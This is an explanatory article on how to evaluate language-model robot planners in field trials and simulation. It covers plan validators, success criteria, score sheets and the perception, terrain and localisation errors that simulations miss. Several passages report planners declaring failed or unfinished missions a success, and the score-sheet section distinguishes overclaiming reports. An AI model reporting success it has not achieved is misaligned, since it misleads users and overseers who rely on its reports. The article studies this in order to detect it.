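# Evaluating language-model robot planners in the field, and why simulation results may not transfer to outdoor missions

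## What a language-model robot planner does and how it can be tested

A language-model robot planner is a large language model, together with its prompt and software interfaces, that chooses a robot's next high-level actions based on an instruction and a map. The model takes in text and returns an action as text, such as "go to the dock" or "inspect the tower". Conventional robot software then computes how to drive there, so the model does not control the motors directly. Vision-language-action models, by contrast, turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands.

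Robots could plan over maps of labelled objects before language models existed, but a person had to spell out the task. An older planner can handle an instruction to inspect every antenna in a named zone, but not "Communications are down. Why?", which specifies no antenna, place or action. An instruction that implies subtasks and targets without naming them is an incomplete specification. Language models appeal to roboticists mainly because they can often fill in the missing steps, having been trained on a great deal of text about storms, radio towers and repairs. A mission is one complete task given in natural language, from the instruction to the robot's final report or stop.

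### One mission through SPINE

*SPINE* (Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner for outdoor missions from the University of Pennsylvania. Most earlier language-model planners received a complete map in advance or worked in small indoor spaces. SPINE's planner starts with a prior map, made before the mission from satellite images, drone surveys or earlier missions. Prior maps are often partial or out of date. In one of the team's outdoor missions, a fence put up after the satellite pass blocked the route the robot had to check.

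SPINE's map is a semantic map, a graph of labelled places and objects that the language model receives as text. Region nodes represent points on open ground, and object nodes represent things such as a truck or a radio tower. An edge between two regions means that the robot can drive from one to the other, and an edge between an object and a region means that the object is visible from that region. Each node has coordinates and may also have a short description, for instance that a car is damaged.

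At planning step *k* the model receives four inputs: the instruction *S*, the current map *M*ₖ, the list of past actions *a*₁:ₖ, and any feedback *f* on its last proposal. It returns a sequence of proposed actions. In slightly simplified notation,

π_g(S, Mₖ, a₁:ₖ, f) → a′

where π_g is the plan generator (the language model with its prompt) and the prime marks the actions as unchecked. A plan validator, π_v, then compares the proposal with the map:

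π_v(a′, Mₖ) → (f, a)

A plan validator is software that checks that a proposed action is correctly formed and physically feasible before the robot executes it. Here it returns the actions that passed, *a*, and feedback on any that did not. The model plans several actions ahead, but the robot executes only the first. The robot's mapping software then reports what has changed, and the model plans again from the new map. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning.

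The model has to build every plan from eight actions.

| Action | What the robot does | What the validator checks |
|---|---|---|
| `goto` | Drives to a region on the map | Syntax, reachability |
| `map_region` | Drives to a region and reports the objects it detects | Syntax, reachability |
| `explore_region` | Drives to a region and looks for new ground within a set radius | Syntax, reachability, explorability |
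| `extend_map` | Tries to add a region at given coordinates, usually beyond the known map | Syntax, explorability |
| `inspect` | Drives to an object, takes a picture and puts a question about it to a second model that reads images | Syntax |
| `set_labels` | Changes the list of things the object detector looks for | Syntax |
| `clarify` | Asks the user a question | Syntax |
| `answer` | Reports to the user and ends the mission | Syntax |

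Ravichandran and colleagues illustrate the loop with a toy mission, "I need to cross the river." The map holds two regions, a starting point at (0, 0) and a dock at (0, 1), with an edge between them. A boat at (0, 2) is not on the map. The model's reply gives a goal (find the user something to cross with), an object to look for (a boat), a reason (boats are often near docks) and a plan (map the dock, then replan). The detector now looks for boats. The robot drives to the dock, the mapper finds the boat and adds it to the graph with an edge to the dock, and the model receives this update as a line of text. On the next pass, the model returns an `answer` action that tells the user about the boat.

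In this example, only the inference from river to boat to dock needs a language model. But the example also assumes that the robot can locate itself, that the way to the dock is clear, and that the detector recognises a boat when the camera points at one.

The validator covers some of this. Its syntax check requires an action that exists, with arguments of the right type. Its reachability check requires a path to the target within the current map. If there is none, the feedback lists the unreachable nodes and suggests places to explore. The explorability check applies where the robot must leave the known map, and it overlaps with driving. The robot moves towards the goal over obstacle-free ground until it arrives or meets an obstacle, and the system reports the outcome to the model. If the model produces no valid plan within its allowed attempts, the system notifies the user and invites a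 new instruction.

These checks matter because language models invent things, including roads, and they matter more when the prior map is less detailed. They have two limits. The first is that the validator compares a plan with the map, and the map can be wrong. Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) paired SPINE with a drone and point out in *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* that SPINE's spatial checks depend on perception. If the map shows a drivable edge where a wall stands, `goto` passes the check. SPINE detects the error only when the driving software fails to find a way round and times out. SPINE then deletes the edge and plans again. This repair works for walls but not for ditches, which the ground robot in these trials could not detect, so the team used the prior map partly to keep the robot away from them. The planner could not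 itself verify traversability, meaning whether a given robot can safely cross a given piece of ground.

The other limit is that plans are not checked against the purpose of the mission. An `answer` action needs only correct syntax, so a wrong answer in the right format is accepted. The simulated communications mission had two radio towers to inspect, but in some runs the model ended the mission after finding the first one damaged. Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence*, report a clearer case from a later planner for robot teams, in which the model misread a report that a subtask had failed and declared the mission a success. They regard checking a plan against the aim of the mission as an open research problem.

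### The parts outside the language model

Most of the software on SPINE's outdoor robot, a small wheeled Clearpath Jackal, handles perception and navigation rather than language. Faster-LIO estimates the robot's position from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. GroundGrid separates free ground from obstacles in the same scans. GroundingDINO finds objects in camera images from text labels, a tracker merges repeated sightings of the same object, and LLaVA, a model that reads images, writes the descriptions. MoveBase, a standard navigation package, steers the robot at a target speed of half a metre per second. All of these programs run on board the robot.

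The language model, GPT-4 in the original paper, does not run on the robot, so each planning step needs an internet connection. *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of mesh radios for field deployments, with extra relay nodes to extend the range and a 5G or satellite link to the internet. Researchers working on small models that run on the robot itself aim to remove the need for that chain in planning.

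Any of these parts can end a mission even when the plan is sound. In one of the missions that Cladera and colleagues ran, a gust of leaves blew around the lidar and the robot permanently lost track of its position. This was an extreme case of odometry drift, the accumulated error in a robot's estimate of where it is. Another mission ended when the robot lost its radio link and could no longer reach the planner. The original SPINE robot's lidar registered nothing closer than about a metre, so nearby obstacles vanished from the map and the robot tried to drive through one until a person stepped in. The same thing happened to a comparison system that received step-by-step human instructions, so the language model was probably not the cause.

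A takeover is any moment during a mission when a person takes control of the robot. An unaided success is a mission that meets all its success criteria without a takeover. The second term is useful because published success rates sometimes include missions with takeovers. For example, the 2025 field paper by Ravichandran and colleagues counts two missions as completed after brief takeovers.

A mission score therefore measures the language model, the sensors, the driving software and the radio together, which can hide what went wrong. *Dear LLaVA, Please Drive* (2026) breaks down the results of 35 real-world runs by a robot driven by a vision-language model. The robot identified the right target in 31 runs, reached its goal in 27 and stayed within the safety criteria in 25. It did all three in 23, or 65.7%. The weak point was safety in the delivery runs and reaching the goal in the first-aid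 runs.

One way to tell which failures come from the language model is to replace it with a planner that already knows the right steps. *Alpha* (2026) does this for robot manipulation, with deliberately injected faults. Over 60 matched episodes covering normal, physical and perceptual conditions, a language-model agent and a scripted planner each succeeded 33 times, and they succeeded and failed on the same episodes. *Alpha* concludes that the model has no reasoning deficit under such disturbances. That conclusion is too strong, because an episode that would fail from a physical fault anyway cannot reveal a planning mistake. The result supports the narrower claim that replacing the model with the script would not have prevented any of the 27 failures.

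The Pennsylvania group's newest planner, CLUE, produced similar results on a real robot. It keeps the cycle of proposing, checking against a map, acting and replanning, but now uses GPT-5.1 and runs on a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) reports fifteen tasks, each run once. CLUE completed thirteen, and a version given step-by-step instructions completed fourteen. That version failed once because a depth error put an object in the wrong place on the map, which no instruction could have fixed. CLUE's failures included a failed grasp and a misread request, in which it offered a packing box to someone who needed a cart to carry a robot outside. Only the misreading was an error by the language model. With one attempt at each of fifteen tasks, a difference of one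 task is too small to show that either version is better.

### Kinds of test, in order of realism

Offline plan scoring means judging the text of a plan without executing it. It tests whether the model understands the instruction and can use the action format, but leaves out everything that happens once the robot moves. Ravichandran and colleagues used it to compare language models on eleven instructions with maps stored from earlier missions. GPT-4o produced a correct plan for all eleven, and a small model trained to imitate it scored 72.7%. The test used only short plans because the small model's training data contained no long ones. The researchers also note that this model often responded badly to map updates, a weakness that scoring a single written plan is unlikely to reveal. Offline scoring can easily be repeated thousands of times, so it is useful for screening planners, but it is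 a poor predictor of what happens over an hour outdoors.

In a simulation with perfect perception, the planner receives true information about the result of each action. This tests replanning over many steps without errors in detection, localisation or driving. The simulation does not need graphics. *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) represents a whole environment as a text graph and hides part of it. When the model returns a mapping action, the program reveals the objects that are there. The program was built to generate training examples, but it can also serve as a test. *SayNav* (2023), a study of object search in simulated homes, offers a choice between true object positions and positions inferred from images, and between a perfect and a learned driver, so that the language model's planning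 can be examined by itself.

In a closed-loop simulation, the planner's actions change what it senses next. A more demanding version also simulates the sensors, so the robot's own mapping software has to build the map from artificial camera and lidar data. This tests planning, perception and control together, but leaves out whatever the simulator's makers did not model. SPINE's simulated missions were of this kind, with sensor and control feeds for a wheeled robot in a rural scene of over 40,000 square metres. Perception errors make the planner's task harder. In *HomeRobot* (2023), a benchmark for fetching household objects, every control policy did worse when an actual object detector replaced the simulator's perfect labels.

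A simulated scene can also be a digital twin, which is a copy of a particular real site built from a scan. *PerceptTwin* (2026) automatically builds a similar interactive simulation from the semantic map produced by a robot's own perception software. A planner can try out and revise its plan in this simulation before the robot moves. Any gaps in the map carry over, so an obstacle that the robot missed on site will also be missing from the simulation.

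Staged runs put a real robot among objects or in spaces that the experimenters have arranged. They test the planner with real sensors, motors and delays, but include little that the experimenters didn't plan. Several of CLUE's tasks are staged. In one, the robot has to find a hazardous barrel by pulling tarpaulins off the candidates and reading the signs underneath.

A field trial is a mission run by a physical robot at an outdoor site that was not built for the test. It tests the whole system on real terrain, in real weather and around people who are not part of the experiment, but only under the conditions that occur that day. Ravichandran and colleagues ran their robot teams in an office park that stayed in normal use, so the planners had to handle unexpected objects and hazards. Field trials can also be partly staged. A mission to triage a chemical spill in an office park has a real site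 but an invented emergency, so a report on it should specify which objects the team placed there. Because field trials are slow and expensive, teams tend to run few of them. *G-DRAGON* (2026), which presents another outdoor planner that works from natural-language instructions, reports four long-range navigation trials on a real robot.

Scores from different kinds of test are hard to compare because the tests usually differ in more than realism. Ravichandran and colleagues tested SPINE on three missions in simulation and two different ones outdoors. The simulated robot was larger than the real one, and the outdoor site was about half the size of the simulated one. Any of these differences could explain a gap between the two sets of results. A matched comparison uses the same missions, robot and software in simulation and in the field, so that only the setting differs. Even a field score supports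 a reliability claim only for certain operating conditions (the sites, weather, distances, communications, robots and kinds of instruction the claim covers). Good results within a few hundred metres of the base station don't establish that a planner can work a kilometre away, where the radio link may fail and position errors have had longer to build up.

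## Choosing the missions and defining success

A field evaluation starts with a claim to test. For a language-model planner, a reliability claim has this form: under stated operating conditions, the planner completes missions of a stated class without takeover with at least a stated probability. Written as an inequality,

P(unaided success | mission drawn from M, conditions drawn from C) ≥ p

where M is the class of missions, C is the set of operating conditions and p is the promised probability. An invented example would be that SPINE, on a Jackal robot in office parks of up to 20,000 square metres, in dry weather and with continuous radio coverage, completes inspection missions of two to eight subtasks without takeover at least 90% of the time.

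Each part of the claim settles a choice in the test. The operating conditions determine the sites and the days. If the claim covers rain, some of the missions have to take place in rain, or the team has to remove rain from the claim. The mission class determines where the missions come from. If a team picks five missions it expects to work, the results don't show how the planner performs across the class. The word "completes" has to be defined by criteria that two people could apply to the same run and get the same result.

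The condition "without takeover" needs a rule about help, because people can help a robot without taking control of it. Ravichandran and colleagues gave four missions to a drone that ran a small language model on board. It completed three at the first attempt, but in the other it confused the northern parking lot with the southern one. The researchers note that a follow-up command would easily correct this, but the user would first have to know that the drone was in the wrong place. A strict rule would count a mission as a failure if the user has to correct the robot. It could still allow the user to answer the planner's questions, as long as the answers do not give away the solution.

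The probability of success applies to whole missions, so an evaluation should count completed missions. High scores on single steps can hide a low mission score. If a mission has seven subtasks and a planner gets each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it completes only 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of its missions.

### Existing mission sets

A team designing such a test would ideally take its missions from an accepted set. In 2025 Ravichandran and colleagues wrote that they knew of no evaluation protocol for language-specified missions that need large-scale navigation and mapping in unstructured environments. They listed three requirements for one:

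- **Graded mission complexity.** Missions should become harder in the number of steps, in the difficulty of the associations the planner has to make (from "communications" to "radio tower", for example) or in the amount of exploration.
- **Varied environments.** The sites should differ in appearance and in what they contain. Field roboticists already work in forests, mountains, snow and tunnels.
- **Applicability across robots.** The same procedure should suit wheeled, legged, flying and underwater machines. This is easier for planners that choose waypoints than for models that output motor commands.

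These requirements cover the missions and their settings but not how to judge whether a mission succeeded.

The group's field results suggest adding distance to the complexity scale. Two of its 14 ground missions failed, both during the three runs of a single instruction. Those runs averaged 1,200 metres, while the averages for the other seven instructions ranged from 132 to 450 metres. The recorded causes were odometry drift and loss of communication, so a count of reasoning steps would not have predicted the failures.

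More exploration does not always make a mission harder. When Ravichandran and colleagues simulated 24 missions for robot teams, their baseline, a simpler language-model planner, completed 50% of the exploration missions and 37.5% of each of the two other kinds. It had trouble using large prior maps, and the exploration missions came with much smaller ones. Evaluators should therefore treat a difficulty scale as a hypothesis and check it against their results.

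Several newer test sets meet part of the need. *OpenNav* (2025) reports the same lack of outdoor benchmarks for ground robots that follow language, and uses recordings from a car instead, so no robot acts on the plans. *Offline Vision-Language Navigation with Geometric Goal Localization for Outdoor Environments* (2026) provides 350 outdoor instructions in seven categories, including off-road and winter terrain. Models are scored offline on whether they can break an instruction down into landmarks and actions. *ABot-N1* (2026) uses closed-loop simulations built from scans of 31 real scenes, 15 of them outdoors, but its tasks are to reach a given coordinate or the entrance of a named place, so the planner does not have to work out what the user wants. *X-Nav Technical Report* (2026) studies walks of about a hundred metres from indoors to outdoors by a humanoid robot. It describes a benchmark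 episode as a narrower task than a mission, in which the instruction may change on the way.

MissionBench, introduced in *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing whole missions. It contains 120 simulated drone missions, each with a single instruction such as "Drop a package next to the tent." A multimodal model, which processes images as well as text, receives the drone's camera view and chooses one movement at a time. The researchers tested 22 models, none specially trained for flight, on 30 of the missions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 34.8% of the time. On the same missions, people succeeded 84.4% of the time with a keyboard and 70.0% when restricted to the text commands the models used.

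MissionBench sorts missions into four families (reporting, inspection, manipulation and patrol) but has no difficulty scale. Its reference routes range from 13 metres to more than four kilometres. The target is partly visible from the start, which removes most of the exploration that the Pennsylvania group wanted to grade. The prompt also gives the longest permitted move, which is a quarter of the distance from the start to the reference end point, so a model could work out how far away the goal is, information that a robot in the field does not get. The benchmark covers five varied environments, three of which appear in the scored missions, but only one kind of vehicle.

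The overall success rate also depends on the mix of missions. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 48% of reporting missions, 19% of inspections, 33% of patrols and no manipulation missions. More than half of the scored missions (17 of 30) were reporting missions. If the four families had equal weight, the overall rate would be about 25% instead of 34.8%. Both figures are valid, but they describe different mixes of missions. A field team should therefore set the proportions in advance to match the work the robot will do, and publish the result for each kind of mission.

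Human performance can be used to estimate a mission's difficulty, provided that people use the robot's interface. In MissionBench, people completed 88.9% of patrols with a keyboard but only 16.7% with the text commands. These figures are rough, since three people used the keyboard and two used the text commands, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the patrols were difficult mainly because of the interface.

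Evaluators can measure the effect of an incomplete instruction by giving the same mission in two wordings, one that states the goal and one that only implies it. *Robobench* (2025), a set of tests for multimodal models, did this with the same images and correct answers for both wordings. The model that scored best on explicit goals, with 79.94, scored 61.38 when the goal was implied. In the field, one wording could be "Inspect both radio towers and report any damage" and the other "Communications are down. Why?" If the robot fails with both, the incomplete instruction is probably not the cause.

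### Why incomplete specifications are hard to score

An explicit instruction states most of its own success criteria, but when an instruction is incomplete, the evaluator has to infer them, just as the planner does. Ravichandran and colleagues build this inference into the formal problem behind CLUE, their planner for underspecified tasks. Each instruction has a set of goal states that the robot must infer. The robot scores +1 for giving a final answer in one of those states, −1 for giving one in any other state, and 0 for running out of actions. A wrong answer therefore scores worse than no answer, which makes sense for a user who is about to drive a truck over a bridge because the robot reported it open.

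A mission often has more than one acceptable outcome. Of the 206 instructions in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026), 41 are deliberately ambiguous, such as "Go to the chair" where several chairs would fit. The evaluator has to decide beforehand whether the robot may go to any chair or should ask which one. Free-text reports raise the same problem. In one MissionBench run, the expected answer was "cell tower" and the model reported "red and white antennas". A human checker accepted this, but the language model that Navaratnarajah and colleagues used as a judge rejected it.

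"Nothing found" can also be the right answer. *VLN-NF* (2026) tests this in simulated buildings by rewriting ordinary instructions to name an object that is not there. The robot should search, then report, with evidence, that it could not find the object. The test pairs each rewritten instruction with the original, which has the same starting point and target room, so a robot cannot do well by always giving the same answer.

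Field missions need the same balance. In both of SPINE's route-inspection missions, one simulated and one real, something blocked the route. A planner that reported a blockage without inspecting the route would have been right both times. Some trials should therefore have a clear road, an undamaged tower or no missing robot, and the mission's wording should not indicate which kind of trial it is.

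Finally, the evaluator needs to check the robot's report against independent evidence of what was true at the site, because a robot can report success when it has failed. In MissionBench, a recurring failure is a model declaring the mission complete within the first few steps, while the drone is still far from the target. The Pennsylvania group's planner for robot teams also declared a failed mission a success.

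### A score sheet for "Communications are down. Why?"

In SPINE's simulated communications mission, the prior map shows two radio towers but no route to either. Ravichandran and colleagues list seven implied subtasks: identify the towers as the targets, go to the edge of the known map, find a way to the first tower, inspect it, drive to the second, inspect that, and report. Some runs stopped at the first damaged tower. The researchers call these runs correct but not complete and count them against the planner. They give no other reason why SPINE's simulated success rate was 94.3% rather than 100%. If they had required only that the robot find a possible cause, the rate would have been 100%.

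The instruction does not specify which criterion to use. A user who asks why communications are down might accept one broken tower as the explanation. But if the second tower is also broken, repairing only the first will not restore communications. The stricter criterion is therefore more useful to the user, and the team can write it into a score sheet before the run. The last column below shows how a run would be scored if it stopped after the first damaged tower but otherwise went well.

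| Criterion | Evidence | Stops after first tower |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies both radio towers as targets | Planner's log | Pass, if the log names both |
| Inspects the first tower from a usable viewpoint | Position log and image | Pass |
| Inspects the second tower from a usable viewpoint | Position log and image | Fail |
| Reports the true condition of each tower | Final report, compared with a person's inspection that day | Fail |
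| Claims no more than the evidence supports | Final report | Depends on the wording |
| Touches nothing and stays within the permitted area | Video and position log | Pass |
| Ends the mission itself, within the time limit and without a takeover | Operator's log | Pass |
| **Mission result (every line must pass)** | | **Fail** |

The fifth line separates two reports that would otherwise get the same score. "The first tower is damaged; I have not checked the second" is incomplete but honest. "Communications are down because the first tower is damaged" states a cause the robot has not established. Both fail the mission, but the second is more likely to mislead the user, so the team should count reports of that kind separately.

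The sheet also has to cover what the robot cannot find out. Two towers can look intact while a power cut or a software fault keeps the network down. Ravichandran and colleagues define CLUE's task on the assumption that the robot's cameras can show it everything it needs once it inspects the right place. A field team can either choose only missions where this is true or accept "I found no visible damage and cannot tell the cause" as a correct report.

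Scoring only the final report would miss the early stop in most cases. The two towers can be in four states: neither damaged, only the first, only the second, or both. A planner that stops at the first damage it finds will still inspect both towers if the first is intact, and will report correctly. If only the first is damaged, it will name the right tower without checking the other. Its report will omit a damaged tower only when both are damaged. If a team damages just one tower in every trial, the reports alone will never reveal the fault. The sheet therefore has a separate line for inspecting the second tower, and the state of the towers should vary between trials.

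Requiring every line to pass gives each mission a yes-or-no result, which is necessary for measuring reliability. The results for each line are still worth publishing because they show how far the failed missions got. In MissionBench, GPT-5.4 covered a fair part of the distance to its targets, with a progress score of 45 out of 100, but succeeded in only 2% of missions.

### How the criteria change the result

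The real-world runs in *Dear LLaVA, Please Drive* show how much the headline figure depends on which criteria it includes. A target counted as correctly identified if the robot found the object named in the instruction and located it correctly in three dimensions. The robot counted as reaching the goal if it stopped within 0.8 metres of the goal. A run counted as safe if no part of the robot, including its wheels, touched an obstacle.

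| | Runs | Correct target | Goal reached | Safe | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, indoors | 20 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| First aid, outdoors | 15 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Total | 35 | 31 (88.6%) | 27 (77.1%) | 25 (71.4%) | 23 (65.7%) |

From the same 35 runs, a team interested only in language could report 88.6% success, and a team interested only in arrival could report 77.1%. Only 23 runs (65.7%) met all three criteria, and dropping the safety criterion would have raised that to between 25 and 27. Four of the delivery runs reached the goal but touched something on the way, and two of the first-aid runs were safe but did not reach the goal. The robot's wheels made the contacts in narrow passages, and the researchers attribute them to path-following software that did not account for the robot's full footprint. Someone choosing a language model might reasonably ignore these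 contacts, but a hospital considering the robot for deliveries would have to count them.

The overall figure also combines outdoor runs, which succeeded 11 times in 15 (73%), with indoor runs, which succeeded 12 times in 20 (60%). Only the 15 outdoor runs can support a claim about outdoor missions.

Thresholds matter as much as the criteria themselves. MissionBench accepts an inspection if the drone ends within 5 metres and 15 degrees of the position a human pilot chose, and some navigation benchmarks count stopping within three metres as success. Either threshold would be too loose for a robot handing over a first-aid kit. A tight threshold around a single reference position can also be unfair, because a robot may get an equally good view of a tower from the other side. For an inspection, checking whether the image shows what the user needs to see is better.

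Collision rules vary too. In outdoor scenes, *ABot-N1* counts an episode as successful if the robot arrives with fewer than three collisions, because its simulated obstacles have slightly inaccurate boundaries. This allowance is reasonable in simulation but has no justification on a real site, where every collision is physical contact.

The method of judging text can have an even larger effect. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with exact text matching, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate dropped from 34.8% to 19.1%. In 150 runs that people also judged, exact matching recognised only 44% of the correct reports and the language model recognised 94%, and neither accepted a wrong one. The language model was the better judge, but its instructions allow it to accept a reading with one or two wrong letters or digits, which on a number plate could mean a different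 car. If the exact characters matter to the user, the score sheet should require them.

### Writing the missions and fixing the rules

Developers know which actions their planner has and which requests it handles well, so the missions they write are likely to suit it. People who would use the robot at work are better placed to write the instructions. They need to know the site and the robot's purpose, but should not see the list of actions or earlier results. For Navaratnarajah and colleagues' MissionBench, people wrote all the instructions, with some of the vagueness of real operators' commands, and several team members checked that each mission was solvable. In a field trial, someone who has not tuned the planner should do this check.

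Evaluators can also borrow instructions from earlier work. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) takes 150 from several earlier works and uses them in five real environments. One advantage is that the people who wrote the instructions did not have the tested system in mind. But the instructions were already public, so developers could have practised on them, and language models may have been trained on them.

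The exact wording of each mission should be recorded, because small changes can make a mission easier. SPINE's communications instruction appears in the paper both as "Communications are down, why?" and as "Communications are down. Can you figure out why?" The second is a more direct request for an investigation. Whether that changes SPINE's behaviour is unknown, but a comparison between planners or settings should use one wording throughout.

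The team also has to hold out some missions that nobody uses while developing the planner. This matters even if the team never trains a model, because it can also fit a prompt to a set of missions. SPINE's prompt includes five worked examples and advice that Ravichandran and colleagues wrote to prevent mistakes they had seen during development. Writing such advice is sensible, but a mission that helped to shape it no longer tests how the planner handles a new one. Navaratnarajah and colleagues kept their 30 scored missions separate from the ten they used to study perception and design choices. Outdoors, the team should hold out sites as well as instructions, because it may also have adjusted the object labels, driving software or prior map to a familiar place.

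Repeating a mission is no substitute for testing different ones. In *Embodied-Navigator* (2026), each method completed 100 valid real-robot trials, five for each of 20 instructions. Only four instructions were for outdoor navigation. The repeated trials show how consistently the robot performs those four, but little about how it would perform other outdoor instructions.

In the same trials, the team discarded and repeated a run only if the logs confirmed a mechanical or equipment fault unrelated to navigation. This rule is fair for comparing navigation methods, but a claim that a robot completes missions without takeover should count such runs as failures, because a breakdown also leaves the user without a result. A team that excludes them should report how many there were and narrow its claim accordingly.

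Evaluators have to write down all of these rules before the first run, because after watching a robot come close to succeeding, they may be tempted to read the criteria generously. In the real-robot tests of *Scaffolding Foundation Models into Physical-World Agents Pushes the Frontier of Long-Horizon Navigation* (2026), the starting positions and instructions were the same for every method, but people judged success after each run. Human judgement is hard to avoid with free-text reports. Two people can reduce the risk of bias by separately scoring each run from its logs, without knowing which planner produced it.

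Even a carefully written sheet will not cover every situation. The robot might find an unmapped third mast, or a maintenance crew might already be repairing the first tower. The team should score that run under the existing rules, record the problem, and apply any new rule only to later missions.

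## What simulation leaves out of an outdoor mission

SPINE failed for different reasons in simulation and outdoors. In simulation, it failed because it stopped at the first damaged tower. The outdoor failures were caused by leaves, a lost radio link and obstacles that the sensors missed. Ravichandran and colleagues used a simulator that contained only the conditions its makers had thought to include.

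*Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems*, a survey by Li, An and colleagues (2025), lists assumptions that are typical in tests of software agents but fail on robots: that every action succeeds, that the agent sees the true state of its surroundings, that messages arrive intact and in turn, and that the model responds instantly. The survey is about robot teams, but all of these assumptions can fail for a single robot too. Its clearest evidence concerns perception. In RoCo, a system in which robots plan shared manipulation tasks by exchanging messages, wrong object detections were the main limit on real-world performance.

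SPINE's field results support the point about perception, as long as perception includes sensing the ground, but they give less support to the point about response time. SPINE's outdoor missions averaged 1,126 seconds and 8.3 queries to the language model, or about one query every two minutes. Ten extra seconds per query would have made a mission about 7% longer. Delay matters much more when robots have to move together continuously. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model planned in rounds for a simulated flock, and formations of five robots collapsed towards their centre. A slow wheeled robot can usually wait for an answer, but it can't continue if no answer arrives.

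### Recognising objects

SPINE's planner chooses which objects the detector looks for. For a roadworks mission, it might list construction vehicles, potholes and safety barriers. Ravichandran and colleagues show that a drone's detector given a list of this kind labelled ordinary cars as construction vehicles, buildings as safety barriers and a puddle as a construction worker. They suggest that the detector may be more confident that a car is a construction vehicle when "car" is not among the available labels.

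A mission instruction can lead a robot to map an object that is not there. The planner infers labels from the instruction, and the detector fits what it detects to those labels, even if none is correct. The planner then has apparent evidence of the object it was searching for, and may drive to it or report it to the user. A simulator that supplies perfect labels cannot produce this error, because it labels a simulated car as a car regardless of the labels the planner infers.

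How much a wrong label matters depends on the mission. In two examples from Cladera and colleagues, a falsely detected street sign did no harm, but a falsely detected person did. They also checked the drone's detections by hand on two data sets from an office park. In one, 127 of 708 detections were false, and in the other, 59 of 388 were, so 82% and 85% of the detections were correct. These figures don't count objects the detector missed. In a later search for people, the ground robot correctly identified five people and reported one who was not there. Another person was in the camera's view, but the tracking software failed to register them. If that had been the only person on the site, the planner could have reported the area empty without any error in its reasoning.

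The models that describe images add errors of their own. Ravichandran and colleagues used two vision-language models to look for injured people. The larger one, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), described blood on a person's clothes and identified the person as injured. The smaller one, with 7 billion, also described the blood but identified the person as not injured. A planner that receives only this conclusion as text has no information indicating that the person should be checked again.

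The simplest way to add recognition errors to a simulator is to change or delete a share of the true labels at random, for example 15 to 20% to match the drone's record. Random errors are probably too easy for the planner, though. If each sighting has an independent chance of being wrong, a second look will often correct the first, whereas a real detector may mislabel the same car every time the drone views it from the same side. Random errors also don't depend on the labels the planner chose. Running the real detector on the simulated images solves both problems, but its error rate may be higher or lower on those images than on real ones. To check this, a team can run the detector on photographs from the site, with the labels the planner would choose, and compare the error rates.

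Perfect labels are still useful for testing planning by itself, as in SayNav, but a score obtained with them is not a prediction of how well a robot will perform when it has to find the objects.

### Seeing the ground

Cladera and colleagues describe judging traversability as one of the main bottlenecks in their ground robot. The robot had trouble with small raised obstacles and with negative obstacles, places where the ground drops away, such as ditches and potholes. In one run it did not detect a curb and tried to drive over it.

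The language model has little chance of preventing this. If the sensors miss a curb, the map shows the way across it as drivable. The model chooses that route, the validator approves it, and the driving software detects nothing to steer around, so a person has to take over. The model cannot choose a longer route to avoid the curb, because the curb does not appear in the text it receives.

Maps made from the air can also include routes that a ground robot cannot drive. The drone's software treated roads as drivable ground and joined points on them into a network. Cladera and colleagues found that 9 of 82 connections were false in one office-park data set and 2 of 24 in the other. Some false connections ran through buildings that the software had misclassified as road. Even a correct connection may be impassable, since roads can have speed bumps and potholes that a small robot cannot cross.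 In two long missions at the same office park, of about 760 and 700 metres, SPINE removed 8 and 15 connections after the robot failed to drive along them. The robot drove itself 90% and 93% of the time. Moving vehicles, such as buses and trucks, and small obstacles, such as puddles and potholes, caused most of the takeovers in the first mission.

Curbs, holes and traffic are easy to add to a simulated scene, but making simulated sensors miss them as real ones do is harder. Many simulators can give the robot the exact height of the ground at every point, which eliminates such errors from the simulation. In *GLST*, Liang, Ardalan and colleagues (2026) used height scans from a simulator to train a walking robot's navigation policy, which takes no language instructions. On the real robot, a four-legged Spot, the heights came from a map built with depth cameras. The researchers report that simulated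 and real maps still differed, that the robot did not always perceive chairs and tables reliably, and that its map could not represent overhangs correctly.

The most useful simulation for a language-model planner would include curbs and ditches and use the robot's own software to build the map from simulated lidar data. The team would then have to drive the robot manually on real ground to check that the software misses the same kinds of obstacles there as in simulation. If it detects every simulated ditch but few real ones, the simulated takeover rate will be too low.

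### Keeping track of position

The robot that encountered the leaves was on a mission of about 1,200 metres to some red houses. Its software estimated its movement mainly from lidar scans. This generally works because most of what a lidar detects outdoors stands still, so an apparent shift in the scene means the robot has moved. Leaves blowing around the sensor break that assumption by adding false returns to the scans.

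A position error is hard for the planner to detect. The mapping software adds new objects at the wrong coordinates, and a command to drive to a region takes the robot somewhere else, but the text that the language model receives still contains valid names and plausible numbers. The validator cannot catch the error because it relies on the same wrong position.

The system's design contributed to this failure. The robot carried a satellite positioning receiver, but the team used it only to record the starting point, so that the drone's map and the robot's would align. After that, the robot relied on lidar for its position and used another sensor to correct its heading. Regular satellite corrections might have limited the drift, although they can also be inaccurate near tall buildings or under trees.

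Drift also does more harm on long routes. If a robot driving in a straight line misjudges its heading by a constant one degree, it ends up about 3.5 metres off course after 200 metres and about 21 metres off after 1,200. It might still have the right house in view when it is 3.5 metres off, but at 21 metres it could be inspecting a different one.

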